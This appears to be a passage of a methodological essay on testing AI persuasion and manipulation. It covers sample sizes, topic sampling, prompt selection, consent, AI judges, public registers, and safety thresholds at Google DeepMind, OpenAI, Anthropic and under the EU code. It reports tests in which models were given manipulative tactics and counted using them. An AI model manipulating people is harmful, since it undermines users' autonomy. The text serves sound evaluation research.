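| 3,500 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 9,800 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

A study of 200 people, split into two groups, can show that an openly persuasive conversation works, since such effects are often 9 points or more, but it is too small to measure an effect of 1 point. Without a pre-test, only about 6% of studies this size would find a significant result when the true effect is 1 point. Of those that did, all would overstate the size of the effect at least sevenfold, and about one in five would get its direction wrong.

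Comparing effects between subgroups requires even more people. To detect a 1-point difference between the effects on younger and older participants, a study with two equal age groups needs four times the sample, or about 14,000 people in each treatment group even with the pre-test.

A missing sample-size calculation is a bad sign. So is one based on the effect in a small published study, because it carries publication bias into the new study. A team that expects a 5-point effect because a journal article reported one would recruit about 390 people per group. If the true effect is 2 points, the study would have a 20% chance of detecting it.

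### Topics and models

Recruiting more people can't make up for testing too few topics. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues, which suggests a standard deviation between issues of roughly 2 points. If a team picks k issues at random and the true effects have a standard deviation of τ across issues, the standard error of the average is

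$$SE = \sqrt{SE_{\text{people}}^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{k}}$$

With ten issues and a τ of 2, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.63 points. The average effect across policy issues in general would be uncertain by more than 1 point in either direction, however many people took part. Reliably detecting a 1-point average effect would take at least 31 issues.

An evaluation needs to test several issues only if it makes claims about issues in general. A study of one referendum can use a single topic if its conclusions are only about that referendum. Generalizing across fields is riskier still. King reports that in Google DeepMind's later experiments, an AI's success at manipulating people in one domain did not predict its success in another, so a test on investments is a poor guide to health advice. It is a warning sign when a paper draws conclusions about "AI persuasion" from a single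 issue, particularly if the researchers chose that issue because opinions on it change easily.

The paper should describe the model with the same care, giving the exact version, the date, the full prompt and the settings, because two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points in the British experiments. It should also say whether the test concerns misuse or ordinary use. To find out what a malicious user could achieve, Google DeepMind told its model to persuade people and gave it a list of manipulative tactics it could use. In a test of ordinary use, the model should get the instructions that real users or companies give it. A misuse test with a weak prompt could easily underestimate the risk, and the results of a well-designed one overstate what happens to ordinary users.

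### Confirming the best prompt on new people

When a team tests many prompts, the one that scores best usually does so partly by luck, so the study needs two stages. In the first, the team tries its prompts on fairly small groups and picks the best one. In the second, it tests only that prompt, on new participants, and reports this second estimate as the headline result.

The second stage also needs a new control group. If the first control group's answers were low by chance, every prompt looked too effective, and reusing that group would carry the error into the second stage.

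A team that can recruit only one sample can split it at random, choose the prompt with one half and estimate its effect with the other. This makes the estimate less precise, but avoids the inflation that comes from choosing and testing a prompt on the same people. If a paper reports the effect of its "best" prompt and mentions only one group of participants, the figure is probably too high.

### Guesses about the purpose

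To limit demand effects, a study can mix the main question with unrelated ones and ask it again later in a survey that appears to come from someone else, as Walter did. The control group can talk with an AI that argues about a different topic, so that both groups know they have talked with a persuasive chatbot. This control only partly solves the problem, because the treatment group can still tell which answer its chatbot argued for.

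The team can also measure the problem directly by telling some extra participants which result the researchers expect, without trying to persuade them, and recording how far their answers move. If a blunt hint moves answers by only 1 point, a subtler hint is unlikely to explain a 9-point effect.

At the end of the study, researchers should ask all participants what they thought it was about. If the effect appears mostly among people who guessed correctly, it may not be real. This check isn't conclusive, because people who paid close attention may have been both more persuaded and better at guessing.

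### People who leave

Randomly assigned groups can stop being comparable if more people leave one than the other. Suppose nobody leaves the control group, but 6% of the treatment group quit because the chatbot annoys them. If those people would have rated the policy 30 points lower than the ones who stayed, the treatment group's average is 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 points too high, even if the AI changed nobody's mind. A study designed to detect a 1-point effect would probably report this difference as real.

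To limit bias from people dropping out, researchers can assign participants to groups as late as possible, ideally once the chat window is open, and give the control group a conversation of the same length. They can also send a one-question survey to people who left. They should analyze all participants in the groups they were assigned to, and plan to test how the result would change under pessimistic assumptions about missing participants.

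A reviewer should check the dropout figures for each group and whether initial opinions differ between the groups among people who finished. Excluding people for something they did after assignment, such as ending the conversation early, is also a warning sign, because people who find a chatbot unconvincing are presumably more likely to stop talking to it.

### Actions, later measurements and natural exposure

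Since the prompts that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce the most petition signatures, a study meant to predict actions should measure one. Ideally the action requires the participant to give something up and resembles the one that matters outside the study. The action measure also needs its own sample-size calculation. Detecting an increase from 10% to 11% in the share who sign takes about 14,700 people per group, and a pre-test usually reduces the required sample less than it does for opinions. A study with 3,500 people per group could detect an increase of about 2 percentage points.

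Stated intentions are a weak substitute for actions. Counting an action in only one place can also mislead, as the vaccination reminder at UCLA Health showed.

The follow-up also requires a larger sample. If 39% of an effect remains after a month, detecting it then takes about 6.6 times as many people as detecting the immediate effect, because the required sample is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size (1/0.39² ≈ 6.6). If only 70% of participants return, the study has to recruit about 9.4 times as many. Two follow-ups, perhaps after one month and six, are better than one because effects seem to fade fastest at the beginning. Reviewers should be wary of a retention figure that compares different people at the two times, or a claim that an effect "persisted" because a small study found no significant decline.

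In a field arm, people use an ordinary service and may or may not encounter the persuasive AI, and the result includes everyone assigned to the arm. If 10% of users encounter the AI's arguments and are moved 9 points by them, the average effect is 0.9 points, and the study needs about 12,100 people per group, or 4,400 with the pre-test. Reporting only the people who engaged would replace this average with the effect on an unusual tenth of users.

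### Consent and debriefing

Researchers can hide their hypothesis and still get consent. Participants can agree beforehand to talk with an AI that might try to influence them or give them false information, without learning which opinion the study measures. Everyone should see the same consent wording, because a warning shown only to the treatment group could change the effect. Google DeepMind's participants gave consent, and an ethics committee approved the study. The committee is part of the company, but its chair and members are outside academics.

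Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the AI was doing and correcting anything false. This conflicts with the follow-up, because a good correction removes the effect researchers want to measure a month later. A reasonable compromise is to study lasting effects using accurate arguments on ordinary policy questions, where an ethics committee might allow a delayed debriefing. In tests of deception or harmful advice, researchers should debrief participants immediately, even if that means giving up the follow-up.

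A debriefing can also fail, so the team can ask the main question again afterwards and compare the answers with people's initial opinions. Skipping consent can keep a study from being published in full, as happened with the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

### AI models as participants and judges

An AI model can answer survey questions in the role of a voter, and thousands of such answers cost very little. But a larger simulated sample only gives a more precise estimate of how the model answers. If the model overestimates persuasion by 5 points, adding another 10,000 simulated voters will reduce the standard error without correcting the overestimate.

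When Vaccaro recently ran different versions of one psychology experiment on AI models, the results varied so much that agreement with human data in any one version could be luck.

Google DeepMind used simulated people for a narrower purpose, to count manipulative tactics. One chatbot played a person making a decision, Gemini 3 Pro talked with it, and an automated check counted the tactics Gemini used. Gemini 3 Pro used more of them than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the study with human participants found no significant difference in how effectively the two models influenced people. With 421 people talking to each model, that study was too small to rule out an important difference. It had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. The company's later, larger study also found no consistent link between tactics and influence, so counting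 tactics in simulated conversations can't replace measuring people's reactions.

AI judges are more reliable on questions with checkable answers. In the British experiments published in 2025, the automated accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But even human ratings of persuasiveness are a poor guide to how much a message changes opinions.

Agreement between two AI judges is weak evidence that they are right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents carry out a meta-analysis of how well people and AI work together. A second agent, from a different model family, largely agreed with the first, but the researchers warn that different models may make the same errors. Their own checks covered only 30 papers at each stage, and even if a check of that size found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 10%.

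Simulation is still useful for finding broken software and deciding which prompts to test on people. A model's prediction of each participant's final answer can also work like a pre-test, provided it uses only information from before the conversation. Bad predictions would then add little precision, but they wouldn't bias the comparison, because the researchers still assign real people at random. The clearest sign of misuse is a study that reports a headline effect on "people" without any human data on the same topics.

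### Registers and self-updating meta-analyses

Preregistration makes a single study easier to check, but outsiders still can't see how many other studies a company ran. A public register of all persuasion tests would show them. Developers would enter each test before the first participant took part, listing the model version, topics, main outcome, sample size and the date the results are due. Sensitive details could stay sealed until the company released the model.

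Such a register would reveal unpublished tests of AI, as the nudge units' complete records did for nudges. Suppose 12 of 20 registered tests report an average effect of 10 points, and the other eight found no effect but went unreported. The average across all 20 is 6 points, but without a register, nobody outside the company would know that the eight tests existed. Many overdue results would be a warning sign, as would a published test missing from the register.

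Registers are most useful if someone keeps combining the results of the studies they list. A living meta-analysis repeats its search for studies at regular intervals and publishes an updated estimate each time. Reviews of AI persuasion need these updates because new models quickly replace the tested ones.

*LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to studies of whether generative AI helps people learn mathematics. The team updates it every two months. The sixth version, from November 2026, added five studies and removed two, and the average effect fell from 0.57 to 0.52. The notes to each version list the changes in studies and methods, so readers can see why an estimate moved.

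An ordinary meta-analysis is much harder to correct. Strohmaier and colleagues describe a widely cited 2025 meta-analysis by Wang and Fan, which reported substantial benefits of ChatGPT for learning. Six days later, Bartoš and colleagues published a reanalysis that found substantial publication bias, but the reanalysis got much less attention. The journal retracted the original almost a year later.

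Automation makes frequent updates easier but creates new ways to miss studies. The AI agents run by Vaccaro and colleagues screened 15,495 records, rejected 13,092 of them on the title and abstract, and included 420 papers. If only 1% of the rejected records were eligible, the analysis missed about 130 papers, and a check of 30 rejected records would have about a three-in-four chance of finding none of them. The system also accepts only peer-reviewed papers, so frequent updates do not recover unpublished results. *LLAMA LIMA* includes preprints, which helps with results that are merely slow to appear in a journal.

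Every update to a meta-analysis is another chance for a false positive. If the true effect is zero and an analyst runs a 5% significance test on all the data so far after each of five equal batches, at least one of the tests will be significant about 14% of the time. The analyst therefore needs a stricter threshold at each update.

### What AI companies and the EU require

Some AI developers have rules for which capabilities call for extra safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The framework calls this threshold exploratory and gives no effect size.

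Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its main threshold for manipulation, so that a model gets a closer assessment before it reaches the main one. In November 2025 the company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the main threshold. The model influenced people more than flashcards did on most measures, but its results were not near the alert thresholds. The report's text doesn't give their values, so outsiders can't judge how large the margin was.

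OpenAI has moved in the other direction. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* rated persuasion from low to critical, alongside risks such as cyberattacks, but its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the tracked categories. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or as part of its existing rules. OpenAI's measures may well reduce harm, but none commits the company to act if a test finds an effect above a certain size.

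Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None concerns persuading the public. The company's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, written partly to comply with a Californian law, does include harmful manipulation. Anthropic's (2026) description of that framework mentions a tiered system for evaluating capabilities but gives no effect sizes.

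The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, requires signatories to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers must use defined tiers with safety margins to judge whether risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that decisions to develop, release or use a model must depend on that judgement. Developers define the tiers themselves, and the code sets no effect size for manipulation. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the law.

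None of these public descriptions ties a threshold to a stated, measured effect. One reason may be that a single number is hard to justify when effects differ so much between topics and populations. But a company could publish a rule for each high-stakes domain. For example, it could promise extra safeguards unless the 95% interval for the effect on an action that takes money, time or effort, measured a month later, is entirely below 2 percentage points.

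Using the upper end of the interval matters because a company could pass a "no significant effect" test by running a small study. A small study would almost always fail the upper-end rule. If the true effect were zero on the scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, a study would need 9,800 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is below 1 point, the same number it would need to detect a 1-point effect.

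### Checklist

| Decision | What the plan or paper should contain |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | One outcome, chosen before the data |
| Comparison | The alternative people would really face, and a group that sees nothing if possible |
| Smallest effect that matters | A number, with a reason from the decision at stake |
| Registration | A public plan dated before the first participant, or a registered report |
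| Sample size | A calculation for the main outcome, including expected dropout |
| Topics | A sampling rule, and conclusions no broader than the topics tested |
| Model | Exact version, date, prompt and settings, and whether the test concerns misuse or ordinary use |
| Best prompt | The number of prompts tried, and an estimate from new participants with a new control group |
| Hidden purpose | Filler questions, and a final question about what people thought the study was for |
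| Dropout | Figures for each group, and an analysis of everyone assigned |
| Action | An observed action with some cost, counted wherever it happens |
| Delay | A planned follow-up of the same people, with an interval for the effect that remains |
| Field arm | Natural exposure, with results for all users |
| Ethics | Consent, a debriefing, and a check that the debriefing worked |
| AI participants or judges | Validation against people on the same task |
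| Publication | An entry in a public register, with a due date for the results |
| Safety claim | An upper limit on the effect, not just a non-significant result |
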